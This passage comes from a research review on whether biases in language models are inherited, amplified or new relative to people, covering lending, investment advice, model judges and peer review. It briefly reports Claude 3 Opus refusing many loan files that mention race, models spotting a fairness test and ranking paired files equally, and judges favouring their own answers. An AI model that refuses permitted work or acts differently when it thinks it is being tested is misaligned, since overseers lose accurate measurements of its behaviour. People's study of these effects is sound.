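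Post-training can change a bias in ways that its data would not suggest. OLMo 3 wrote about women more often after each post-training step, but Gadhia and colleagues found only 7.7% more female words than male ones in its instruction data, where most of the 15 occupations they studied appeared mainly with men. The base model already gave nearly all of 84 occupations a higher share of women than labour statistics do, so the shift toward women had begun before post-training.

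A bias from pretraining is not necessarily human, because a model can draw conclusions from the text that none of its authors held.

### Copying people without understanding them

Yechiam and Tarabeih ran four studies of how ChatGPT-4o and Qwen copy people. Two used invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one, the researchers told the models that people had chosen 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. This shows a real preference, because those people gave up money to get Tenits. The models then chose between a guaranteed amount of one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. When the guaranteed amount was also 10, 37.5% of the runs took it when it was in the currency people preferred but not when it was in the other. When it was 5, half the value of the lottery, 17% still did so.

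In the companion study, people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would do the same, so the choice doesn't show a preference for Tenits. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. ChatGPT treated the choice as a preference in every written answer.

The other two studies concerned loss aversion. The models accepted or refused bets on a coin toss that could win $6 or lose a smaller or larger amount. Yechiam and Tarabeih calculated each run's loss aversion, λ, as

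λ = ½ × (6 / smallest loss refused + 6 / largest loss accepted)

A run that accepts a $4 loss and refuses a $5 loss scores ½ × (6/5 + 6/4) = 1.35. A run that weighs gains and losses equally accepts a $5 loss, refuses a $7 loss and is indifferent to a $6 loss, so it scores 1.10 if it refuses the $6 loss and 0.93 if it accepts it.

In one of these studies, the prompt described an invented experiment. Qwen averaged 1.74 after reading that people were loss-averse and about 0.93 after reading that they sought gains. ChatGPT moved less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. Changing the experiment's stated size from 43 participants to 10,583 made no detectable difference.

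Qwen's score of 1.74 is almost exactly the 1.75 that results from accepting a $3 loss and refusing a $4 loss. The report said that half of the participants accepted the $3 loss and 55% refused the $4 loss. Qwen therefore seems to have treated the majority's choice as a rule, which would turn a narrow majority into near unanimity.

In the remaining study, the models read abstracts of real reviews of loss aversion. ChatGPT's λ was 1.79 after an abstract that reported 1.96 in people, and 1.04 after one that reported 1.07. With no abstract it was 1.09, and an agent with no loss aversion could score that high. Qwen's λ ranged only from 1.05 to 1.17. The prompt told the models to use only information from the abstract, which is close to asking them to imitate it. The currency studies are better evidence of copying because they asked for the model's own preferences.

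If a model learns a bias from papers about bias, whether that bias is human depends partly on whether the papers are right. One review, co-written by Yechiam, reported a loss-aversion figure of 1.07 after reanalysing data from another review that had reported 1.96. If the lower figure is correct, a model that learned from the higher one would be more loss-averse than people, but the exaggeration would have come from the research literature.

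A bias can also come from a description that is true of no real person. The participants in the invented experiment did not exist, and their reported choices of 12 Tenits and 11 Tanas showed no preference that a model could copy. These results count against the idea that people have every bias that models learn from text about people. They do not yet show that the bias is new, because Yechiam and Tarabeih did not give the reports to people, who might make the same mistake.

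### Three meanings of "new"

A model's bias can differ from human bias in content, mechanism or size. The content is new if the model favours something that people do not. The mechanism is new if the model makes the same kind of error as people but by a different process. If only the size differs, the bias is an amplified or reduced human bias. Comparing the model's average gaps with a human baseline can reveal new content or a different size, but not a new mechanism.

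Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, found that people and models made similar choices on average but through different mechanisms. Both chose between two options 100 times and saw the results of both options after each choice. Option A always gave 0 points. Option B gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points the rest of the time, for an average loss of 0.1 points. People chose B 71% of the time, as if they gave the rare loss too little weight. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and on how it received the earlier results.

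The averages suggest an amplified bias, but the models and people chose quite differently after a loss. The models mostly avoided B for one round and then went back to it. People were most likely to choose B three rounds after a loss, and then slowly became more cautious. The rule "choose whatever paid more last time" matched 81% to 98% of the models' choices in this game and 67% of people's. Following that rule would mean choosing B 90% of the time, so the models could neglect rare losses without misjudging how rare they were.

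The difference in the size of the bias is less certain. GPT-4o mini was less biased than people in a version with a rare gain, and only 110 people took part, divided among four games.

Another way to test for a shared mechanism is to change something that affects the human bias and see whether the model's bias changes too. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,648 people made decisions after an easy or a demanding conversation with a chatbot. The demanding conversation strengthened some of their biases. When models were asked to predict these people's choices, their predictions showed the same pattern, and the GPT-4 family matched people more closely than GPT-5 did. Because the models were predicting human choices, the result shows that they had learned how mental effort affects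 people, but not that a demanding conversation affects their own decisions in the same way.

The table applies the three meanings to four biases.

| Bias | Content | Mechanism | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect of rare losses in repeated choices | Same as in people | New: follows the latest result | Larger |
| Loss aversion after reading about it | Same as in the report | Probably new: copies a description | Depends on the report |
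| Stereotypes in the hiring game | New beliefs about invented groups, which people also form | Similar: stops trying alternatives too soon | Larger |
| AI–AI bias for products | New: people preferred human descriptions | Unknown | Not comparable, because people lean the other way |

Some disagreements, such as whether the hiring game shows a new bias or an amplified one, arise because people use different columns of this table.

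### Option order and labels

A model's preference for an answer label can look like a moral preference. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined an experiment by Takemoto in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The models chose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", but the program that wrote the dilemmas had distributed the victims unevenly between the two cases. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to favour larger groups over smaller ones, men over women and pets over people, each about 75% of the time.

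Oh and Demberg then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the dilemmas. Llama 2 chose "(B)" in nearly all of its valid answers, and almost all of its apparent moral preferences reversed. On new dilemmas with an even distribution of victims, two OLMo models showed almost no preference about many of the features that varied.

Distributing labels evenly across the options stops a preference for one label from biasing the average, but it does not make the answers stable. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four models in this test, gave the same answer to all 16 wordings of a dilemma only 13% of the time. It fairly reliably saved people over pets and more lives over fewer. When the victims differed only in gender, its answers to three wordings were inconsistent in 70% of cases, close to the 75% expected from random answers, so the model had almost no stable preference about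 gender.

A model can show a human bias when asked one way and the opposite bias when asked another. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on various tasks. All eight rated the expert higher on average, as people had in an earlier study. The models then saw ten predictions from each and bet on either the expert or the algorithm. Each was the better predictor equally often, but when the task was predicting students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time. People in a classic experiment had avoided the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

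### Unrepresentative people

The human results that Bo and colleagues used for comparison date from 2015 and 2019, and people's trust in algorithms may have changed since. A human baseline can also be misleading if the participants don't represent the population. Suppose a bias measures 2 points in people under 40 and 10 points in older people, and half the population is under 40. The true average is 6 points. If 90% of the volunteers in an online study are under 40, the measured average will be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 points. A model with a 6-point bias will then seem to have more than doubled the human bias, although its bias equals the population's true average.

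The right human sample depends on how the model will be used. A bank that wants to replace its loan officers with a model needs a baseline from loan officers working under their usual time pressure, because Pilli and Nallur's results suggest that the same people would show a different bias when less tired or distracted.

### Differences in quality

A test of whether a model judge favors its own answers has to hold the quality of the answers constant. Comparing the judge's choices with the correct answers is not enough, because a judge that got a question wrong may also be bad at grading other answers to it, whoever wrote them.

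In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compared how often a model acting as judge picked its own inferior answer over a better one with how often it picked an equally inferior answer from another model. The difference is the judge's self-preference. In a test of general helpfulness, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own inferior answer 39.1% of the time, only 6.8 points more often than it picked the other model's. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 43.5% and 22.9 points. About half of the earlier findings they rechecked were no longer statistically significant.

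Other controls give mixed results. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 seemed to favour its own selections most, but nearly every other judge rated them highly too. No self-preference remained after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did, even after the researchers corrected for position. The size of the effect depended on whether they compared ranks, scores or wins.

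*Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a model gives its own answers with independent "gold" judgments of their quality. For open-ended questions, the independent judges are often also models. Their judgments can show that one model favours its own answers, but not that all the models prefer text written by models. Detecting that shared preference, called AI–AI bias, requires human judges or questions with checkable answers. Differences in quality also make it hard to tell whether models reviewing conference papers favour famous institutions, because papers from those institutions may be better.

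### The evidence each verdict needs

Every verdict requires people and models to do the same task, with the order, labels and wording varied and quality held constant. Beyond that, the requirements differ:

- **Inherited:** The experiment must be large enough to rule out an important difference between the human and model gaps. Failing to find a difference in a small experiment is not enough.
- **Amplified:** The model's gap must be reliably larger than the human gap, and not just reliably above zero. In the bank example, the gaps of 5 and 12 points differ by 7, with a margin of error of about 6, so 1,000 files in each version are only just enough.
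- **New:** The human sample must be large enough to rule out all but a trivial gap in people. To show a new mechanism, researchers must also find a change that affects people and models differently, such as a recent loss in the repeated choices.
- **Reduced or reversed:** The model must be able to do the task, because random answers shrink every gap towards zero. A reversal also has to survive a change in the form of the question.

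To find out where a bias came from, researchers need checkpoints from the end of pretraining and from each step of post-training, along with the data used at each step. They have to ask questions in a form the base model can answer. They also need several training runs, because chance alone can change a bias. Yahia and colleagues compared ten small models that differed only in their random seeds, and found that scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 percentage points.

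Much of the evidence on where biases come from is based on OLMo, because its developers publish the training data and checkpoints from each stage of training. OpenAI did not release GPT-4's base model, so Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues could measure GPT-4's biases but could not tell which of them came from post-training.

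## Finance

Lending comes closer than most uses of LLMs to meeting these requirements. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, United States lenders report the mortgage applications they receive and their decisions. This gives researchers realistic files for a paired test and some evidence of how people treated similar applicants. Investment has no comparable record, and researchers still lack a human baseline for most of the biases they have found there.

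### Race on a mortgage application

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 1,000 real loan applications from 2022. Each application had six versions, one for every combination of race (Black or white) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). The model read each version separately, recommended approval or denial, and chose an interest rate. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical applications, and the interest rates it chose for Black applicants were 0.35 percentage points higher. Labelling an applicant Black lowered the chance of approval about as much as a 120-point drop in credit score.

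The gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, they were 13.3 percentage points and 47 basis points. On an average loan, the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

All eight models in the study, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in April 2024, charged Black applicants more than white applicants. The approval gap was less consistent, partly because the two Llama 3 models approved almost everyone. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every application from a white applicant but only 74% of those from Black applicants, and when it declined to answer, it often objected to the mention of race. When it did answer, it approved Black applicants 9.8 percentage points less often than white applicants. A lender who looked only at approval rates would miss the difference in how often the model answered.

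Banks are unlikely to tell a model an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tested indirect signals. Distinctively Black names lowered GPT-4 Turbo's approvals by 1.3 points and raised its interest rates by 10 basis points. Interest rates rose by 6 basis points when the researchers changed the applicant's city from the one with the smallest Black share of the population in a state to the one with the largest, with no detectable change in approvals. Names and cities can signal more than race, so race may not explain all of these smaller gaps.

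### How human lenders compare

Human lenders seem to treat applicants more equally than GPT-4 Turbo did when given their race. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2022) found that differences in risk explain most of the racial gap in denials. Risks missing from the data explain at least some of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* (Hurtado and Sakong, 2024) found racial differences in access to loans, even among borrowers with the same bank and loan officer, but almost no difference in cost.

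Bowen and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo with real lenders on another 1,000 mortgages, for which they knew the borrowers' race and actual credit scores. Lenders had approved all of them, so the comparison covers only interest rates. The results appear in slides also titled *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026). The table shows how much higher Black borrowers' interest rates were, in basis points, before and after adjustment for credit score, debt relative to income, and loan size relative to property value.

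| Who set the rate | Gap before adjustment | Gap after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Real lenders | 15 | 3 (not statistically significant) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race not stated | 30 | 6 (not statistically significant) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, race stated | 68 | 43 |

The margin of error is about 14 basis points for the lenders' adjusted gap and about 15 for the model's gap when it was given the borrower's race. The lenders' gap could therefore be zero or moderately large, but it is very unlikely to be as large as the model's.

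Bowen and colleagues argue that the model's higher rates for Black borrowers make little business sense, because Black and white borrowers were about equally likely to fall behind on their payments. That evidence is weaker, because the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 8 percentage points, and only about 10% of all borrowers fell behind.

When the file states the applicant's race, these 2024 models amplify the human approval bias, with a gap of 8.5 points compared with the lenders' 1 to 2. The interest rate bias is amplified if the lenders' small gap is real and new if it is not. When the file gives only names, the models' approval gap is 1.3 points, about the same as the lenders', so it looks inherited. These conclusions are provisional because the human figures come from statistical adjustment of real decisions, not from loan officers reading the same paired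 files.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with five open models and 197 simulated applicants. One prompt gave only the applicant's credit score and race, and a longer one added details such as income, debt and loan size. The human baseline was Popick's 2022 estimate of the racial gap in actual mortgage rates, with and without adjustment for such details. The table shows the extra interest for Black applicants, in basis points.

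| Who set the rate | Short prompt, or no adjustment | Longer prompt, or adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 |
| Human lenders | 13.1 | 6.5 |

With the longer prompt, four of the five models had a larger gap than human lenders. Command R reversed the human bias with the short prompt and amplified it with the longer one, so a conclusion from a single prompt can be badly wrong. The averages also include many decisions with no gap. Llama 3.1 70B, which had the largest gap with the longer prompt, offered the same rate to both versions of the applicant in 83% of cases.

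Cook and Kazinnik also gave the loan officer a race. With the short prompt, Mistral charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white applicants when told it was a white officer, and 37 basis points less when told it was a Black officer. This suggests that the model was partly imitating how it had learned such officers behave, rather than applying a fixed bias of its own.

### Names and newer models

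Later tests that changed only the applicant's name have found little or no bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. For lending, they put 40 names on each of 12 credit files. The models rated applicants one at a time, approved or denied them, and ranked them four at a time. None of the 36 comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

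The lending result is less conclusive for rankings because the experiment could have missed a penalty of less than about 0.13 places. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any group difference in the rankings.

The models also seemed to recognise an obvious test. When only the names differed between four files, the models ranked them equally every time, and they usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias when asked its purpose. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on groups of applicants with different qualifications, balanced so that no race had better files overall.

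Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The model approved 27.27% of applicants with typically white names and 27.13% of those with typically Black names. The two decisions differed in 22 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so the test could have detected a gap as large as GPT-4 Turbo's 1.3 points. They also found no bias in the decisions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B.

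The bias these models show in response to names is smaller than whatever part of the human gap comes from discrimination. This conclusion does not extend to other signals of race.

### Neighbourhoods and reasons for denial

Llama 3.1 8B treated loan applicants very unequally when *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) changed their neighbourhood instead of their name. The study took 8,373 real applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations and matched each area with a mostly white one of similar income in the same metropolitan region. The applicant's finances were the same in both versions of each application. Four small open models decided whether to lend and gave reasons for each denial.

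On average, Llama 3.1 8B denied applications from minority areas 12 percentage points more often than the same applications from white areas. The largest gap was in New York, where it denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas and 34.0% of the same applications from white areas. The average gap was 8.8 points for a version of Llama trained further on financial text, 4.1 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.6 for Mistral 7B.

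The prompt stated the percentage of minority residents, a much plainer signal than a name, and omitted the applicant's credit score. The models may have relied on the neighbourhood because they had so little other information, and the gaps might shrink with a complete file.

Mistral's denial rates were nearly equal, but its reasons differed. Among New York applications that it denied in both versions, it gave the reason "Other", which an applicant can do little with, for 51.3% when they came from Hispanic areas and 7.7% when the same applications came from white areas. The finance version of Llama cited credit history more often for minority areas in several states, although the prompt contained no credit history.

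It is unclear whether the neighbourhood bias amplifies a human bias or is new. Real lenders had denied all 8,373 applications, so their decisions cannot show whether they would have treated the white-area versions differently. There is some evidence that the models were not copying lenders, because they cited inadequate collateral more often for minority areas, while real lenders cite it less often for applicants of colour than for comparable white applicants. Lenders do share the models' tendency to give "Other" as a reason more often for applicants of colour. But the findings on lenders concern the applicant's own race, not the neighbourhood, so the comparison is only suggestive.

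### Telling the model to be unbiased

Bowen and colleagues put "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question, which eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and reduced its interest rate gap from 35 basis points to 14. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law was less effective, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

Agarwal and colleagues had much less success. Telling Llama 3.1 8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 percentage points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Telling Qwen to be fair and follow the law raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 and led it to give fewer specific reasons and more "Other" reasons for minority areas.

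The difference could come from the models, since GPT-4 Turbo is much more capable than the four small ones. It could also come from the prompts, because Agarwal and colleagues did not use the chat format each model was trained on, which may have weakened instructions placed at the start. Either way, a lender can't assume that an instruction tested on one model and one signal of race will work on another.

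### Following an analyst's opinion

Models used in investment read documents that contain human opinions. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tested whether these opinions sway a model, using 8,868 analyst reports on companies in nine sectors. The first sentence of each report rates the company bullish, neutral or bearish, and the rest is detailed analysis. Models gave their own ratings based on three versions of the reports: one with the original rating, one without the first sentence and one with a false rating.

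Hu and Zhao's herding score is the share of reports for which the model's rating matches the analyst's. The table gives average scores for five of the models.

| Model | Analyst's rating removed | Analyst's rating included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 91.0% | 97.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% |

High agreement without the rating is expected, because the analyst's views shape the whole report. A model that called every company bullish would agree 72% of the time, because the analysts were bullish that often. The effect of the stated rating is the difference between the columns. For GPT-5 this is only 7.2 points, but without the rating it disagreed with the analysts just 12.6% of the time, so stating the rating removed more than half of its disagreements.

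Following an expert can be reasonable, because the rating could contain information that the rest of the report lacks. The false ratings are a better test, since Hu and Zhao chose them arbitrarily and they contradicted the analysis that followed. Models still moved towards them. Even GPT-5 and GPT-4 sometimes adopted a false rating, and larger models were not consistently more resistant.

The genuine ratings were not much use either. The analysts called only 26 companies bearish, or 0.3%. Hu and Zhao classified the stocks by their later returns and counted 30% as bullish, 40% as neutral and 30% as bearish. If the analysts' ratings had no connection with these outcomes, they would still match them in

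0.723 × 0.30 + 0.274 × 0.40 + 0.003 × 0.30 = 33%

of cases. The analysts' actual accuracy was about 33%, and so was the models' when they saw the rating. Without it, some models did better than the analysts and others did worse. Removing strongly opinionated sentences from the reports improved accuracy by 2 to 4 points, especially in small models such as Qwen3 8B.

The models' optimism in this experiment is mostly inherited, since it closely follows the optimism of the reports. It is unclear whether their tendency to follow a stated rating is inherited or new. Human investors also follow one another's opinions, but Hu and Zhao did not ask people to rate companies with and without the first sentence, so the models' effect of 6 to 11 points cannot be compared with a human one.

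### Favourite products

Models asked for investment advice keep recommending the same products. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave each of seven models 16,200 requests five times, for a total of 567,000. The requests varied in details such as the investor's budget, time horizon and risk tolerance. Among stocks, the models consistently favoured Apple and Microsoft, and prompts designed to reduce bias did not remove the preference.

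Zhi and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists also use for inequality of income. If a model names n products, sorted from least to most recommended, and recommends product i a total of xᵢ times, the index is

G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ / (n Σ xᵢ)

It is 0 when every product gets the same number of recommendations and approaches 1 when one product out of many gets nearly all of them. The average for stocks was 0.94, or 0.95 when Zhi and colleagues used the amount of money instead of the number of recommendations.

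The index has a serious weakness because it counts only products that the model named at least once. If a model names four stocks 100 times each and never names another, its index is 0. If it then names 96 other stocks once each, its index rises to 0.77, even though its advice has become slightly more varied. The number of stocks named ranged from 278 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2,961 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the models' scores are hard to compare.

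An equal split is also a strange standard for investment advice. A fund that holds the whole stock market puts far more money into Apple than into a small manufacturer, because Apple is worth far more. Zhi and colleagues call product bias a new type of bias because nobody had studied it in models before, but they don't claim that people lack it. Human investors also tend to buy shares in companies they have heard of. No one can say whether product bias in models amplifies a human bias or is new until someone gives the same requests to human investors or advisers.

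### Large companies, contrarian bets and foreign markets

Fame and size usually go together, so the preference for Apple and Microsoft may be part of a broader preference for large companies. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a review of biases in financial uses of LLMs, cites findings that models favour large companies when the evidence about a stock conflicts and are more confident about larger companies. Kong and colleagues suggest that this comes from training text, which covers large, successful companies much more than small or failed ones. If so, the bias comes from pretraining, but it is still unclear how large it is compared with investors' own preference for well-known companies.

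Researchers have also reported that models prefer contrarian strategies, which bet that recent price movements will reverse. People tend to make the opposite mistake and expect recent values to persist, as in the forecasting task that Bini and colleagues used. The models' preference could therefore be a reversed human bias, but forecasting an abstract series differs from choosing an investment strategy, and some real investors chase rising prices while others buy after a fall. It is therefore also undecided whether this bias amplifies a human one or is new.

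Researchers have reported that models trained in the United States are over-optimistic about Chinese companies, a bias that may be new rather than amplified from humans. Human investors tend to show home bias, putting more of their money into companies from their own country than a well-diversified portfolio would. A model that copied American investors should therefore be wary of Chinese companies.

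English text may contain less of the bad news about Chinese companies that local investors read, which could explain the model's over-optimism about them. The over-optimism would then come from missing information rather than a preference for foreign companies. It is not necessarily the reverse of human home bias, because home bias concerns which companies people own, not what they predict. A proper test would have American investors and the models forecast the returns of the same Chinese and American companies.

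Models also have to judge the clients they advise. In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to score the risk tolerance of 1,720 investor profiles from ten countries on a scale from −14 to 28. Neither country nor gender should have affected the score. GPT-4o gave moderate-risk investors an average of 10.7 if they were Chinese and 12.3 if Nigerian, but the differences were generally small and varied from model to model.

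The models made a much larger error with cautious investors from every country. These investors had a target score of −5, and the models' averages were 7 to 13 points higher. This error could lead a model to recommend investments that are too risky for the client. Chawla and colleagues compared the models with a formula, not with human advisers, so it is still undecided whether the country differences and the general overestimate amplify human biases or are new.

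### Look-ahead bias

Investment researchers often backtest a strategy by applying it to past prices to see how much money it would have made. A backtest has look-ahead bias if the strategy uses information that was not available at the time.

Suppose a researcher asks a model trained on text up to 2024 to choose stocks as if it were January 2020. The training text covers the pandemic, the grounded airlines and the boom in video calls. The model recommends selling airlines and buying a maker of video-call software, and the backtest shows a large profit. An investor in January 2020 could not have known any of this, and the model's training text has no such information about next year.

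Even a little memory can make a useless forecaster look skilled. If a model remembers the outcome in a share m of cases and is right with probability a in the rest, its measured accuracy is

m + (1 − m) × a

A model that predicts at random whether prices will rise or fall has an accuracy of 50%. If it has memorized 20% of the outcomes in a backtest, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. It will still score 50% on future prices, so an investor who relied on the backtest would lose money on trading costs.

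Look-ahead bias is an error in the researcher's estimate of how well a model will do in future, caused by testing the model on events it already remembers. It is not a prejudice, because the model's memory may be accurate and the model does not favour a company for some irrelevant feature. People would have the same advantage in such a test, since an investor who lived through 2020 can't forget it when asked to trade as if it had not happened yet. The labels "inherited", "amplified" and "new" therefore don't apply to look-ahead bias.

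It can still interfere with tests for other biases. A model that keeps choosing Apple in a backtest may be biased towards famous names, or it may have learned from its training data that Apple's shares went up. The profits from the backtest would make the preference look like good judgement.

Hiding later documents from a model does not remove the knowledge of later events already in its parameters, and web searches can add more. Kong and colleagues cite a case in which searches restricted to documents from before 2020 still returned material shaped by the 2021 attack on the United States Capitol. Some web pages keep their original date after someone edits them, and search engines rank old pages partly by what later turned out to be important.

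A safer test uses only events from after the model's training ended, and archived copies of any documents it consults. But developers' stated cutoff dates are not fully reliable, since some models have information about later events. Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers on LLMs in finance from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 26.8% mentioned look-ahead bias.

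## Peer review

In peer review, other researchers in a field read a paper before a journal or conference publishes it, list its strengths and weaknesses, and recommend whether to accept it. An editor, or an area chair at a conference, reads the reviews and decides.

Many reviewers now use LLMs to draft or polish their reviews, and some conferences generate reviews with LLMs. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75,800 reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. A program that detects AI-written text had labelled 21% of them as AI-generated. ICLR lets reviewers write with LLMs, but some other conferences forbid it. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers after finding that about 1% of its reviews broke a no-LLM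 rule that the reviewers had agreed to follow.

Researchers know more about human bias in peer review than in investment, because they have run experiments in which people reviewed the same paper with and without its authors' names.

### How names affect human reviewers

Review is single-blind if the reviewers can see who wrote the paper and double-blind if they cannot. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared the two at a conference on web search and data mining. They split the reviewers at random into two equal groups and showed the authors' names and institutions to only one group. Each paper went to two reviewers from each group.

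When reviewers could see authors' names, the odds of a positive review were multiplied by 1.58 for papers from top universities, 1.63 for papers by famous authors and 2.10 for papers from top companies. For example, if reviewers who can't see the names would favour a paper from a top company 40% of the time, the odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 2.10 gives odds of 1.4, or a probability of 58%. The multiplier for papers with a female author was 0.78, which was not statistically significant.

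Part of the effect may come from who reviewed each paper. Reviewers at this conference bid for the papers they want to review, and those who could see authors' names tended to bid for papers from top institutions. A reviewer who chose a paper because they admired the author's earlier work might have liked it even without knowing who wrote it.

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by using a single finance paper by the economists Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The table covers the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author, so an author's name could not have influenced who agreed to review.

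| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

The effect is very large, but it comes from one paper with an exceptionally famous author. The penalty for being unknown was also less robust than the reward for being famous. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were more lenient, and his disadvantage compared with an anonymous author was no longer statistically significant.

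Other studies of human reviewers give mixed results. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment on 530 conference submissions, single-blind reviewers favoured papers with more senior co-authors. Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes research in which hiding names reduced prestige bias less than hoped and made reviewers disagree more. Tomkins and colleagues report that in Rebecca Blank's economics experiment, published in 1991, authors at middle-ranking institutions did better when reviewers saw their names, but authors at the top and bottom did about equally well either way. The human baseline for prestige bias therefore depends heavily on the setting and how famous the author is.

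### Prestige in reviews by models

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, ran a paired test on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with ten papers from the leading journal PNAS. They attributed each paper to 40 invented authors at four real universities. Two were prestigious (Harvard and Stanford), and two were little-known public universities in the same states. The model assessed the papers as an editor and as a reviewer, and gave 402,500 responses in total.

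Affiliation with a less prestigious university lowered the editor's quality scores by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. For a paper that would otherwise score 85 out of 100, either reduction is less than one point. The less prestigious affiliation also raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%. Names that signalled gender or race changed the quality scores by 0.3% or less. However, the gap between women and men in recommended rejections was 1.6 percentage points less favourable to women at the less prestigious universities than at the prestigious ones.

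Howell and colleagues give more prominence to another finding, that showing the author's identity lowered rejection recommendations by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate. This estimate is uncertain because only 500 of the 80,500 recommendations were for anonymous papers. The model recommended rejection in 8.2% of those cases, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the whole difference could be due to chance.

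To look for the associations behind the prestige effect, the researchers had another small model, GPT-4.1-nano, write 8,000 CVs for the same invented authors. It gave tenure, a permanent post, to 54.6% of the men and 31.1% of the women. In national statistics for full-time academic staff, the figures are 53.7% and 40.8%. The gender gap in the CVs was wider than the real one, although GPT-4o-mini's reviews showed hardly any gender bias. GPT-4.1-nano also gave tenure more often to authors at prestigious universities, whereas tenure is actually more common at institutions that do less research.

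### Preferences in the token probabilities

*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 252 ICLR submissions, half of which the conference had accepted. The study attributed each paper to authors at eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities, and compared every rating given under the first group with every rating given under the second.

They measured each rating in two ways. The hard rating is the whole number from 1 to 10 that the model is most likely to write. The soft rating uses the probabilities that the model assigns to all ten numbers:

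soft rating = Σ r × P(r)

Suppose a model gives a paper from a lower-ranked university a 70% chance of a 6 and a 30% chance of a 7. The soft rating is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.30. If the same paper lists a famous university instead, the chances become 68% and 32%, and the soft rating rises to 6.32. The hard rating is 6 both times, so the preference for the famous university shows up only in the soft rating.

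The table shows how often the conference's accepted papers got a higher rating with a highly ranked university, a higher rating with a lower-ranked one, or the same rating with both. The researchers did not report soft ratings for the last two models.

| Model | Hard ratings: high, low, tie (%) | Soft ratings: high, low, tie (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3, 1.5, 94.2 | 68.6, 26.6, 4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7, 1.1, 97.2 | 56.8, 27.7, 15.5 |
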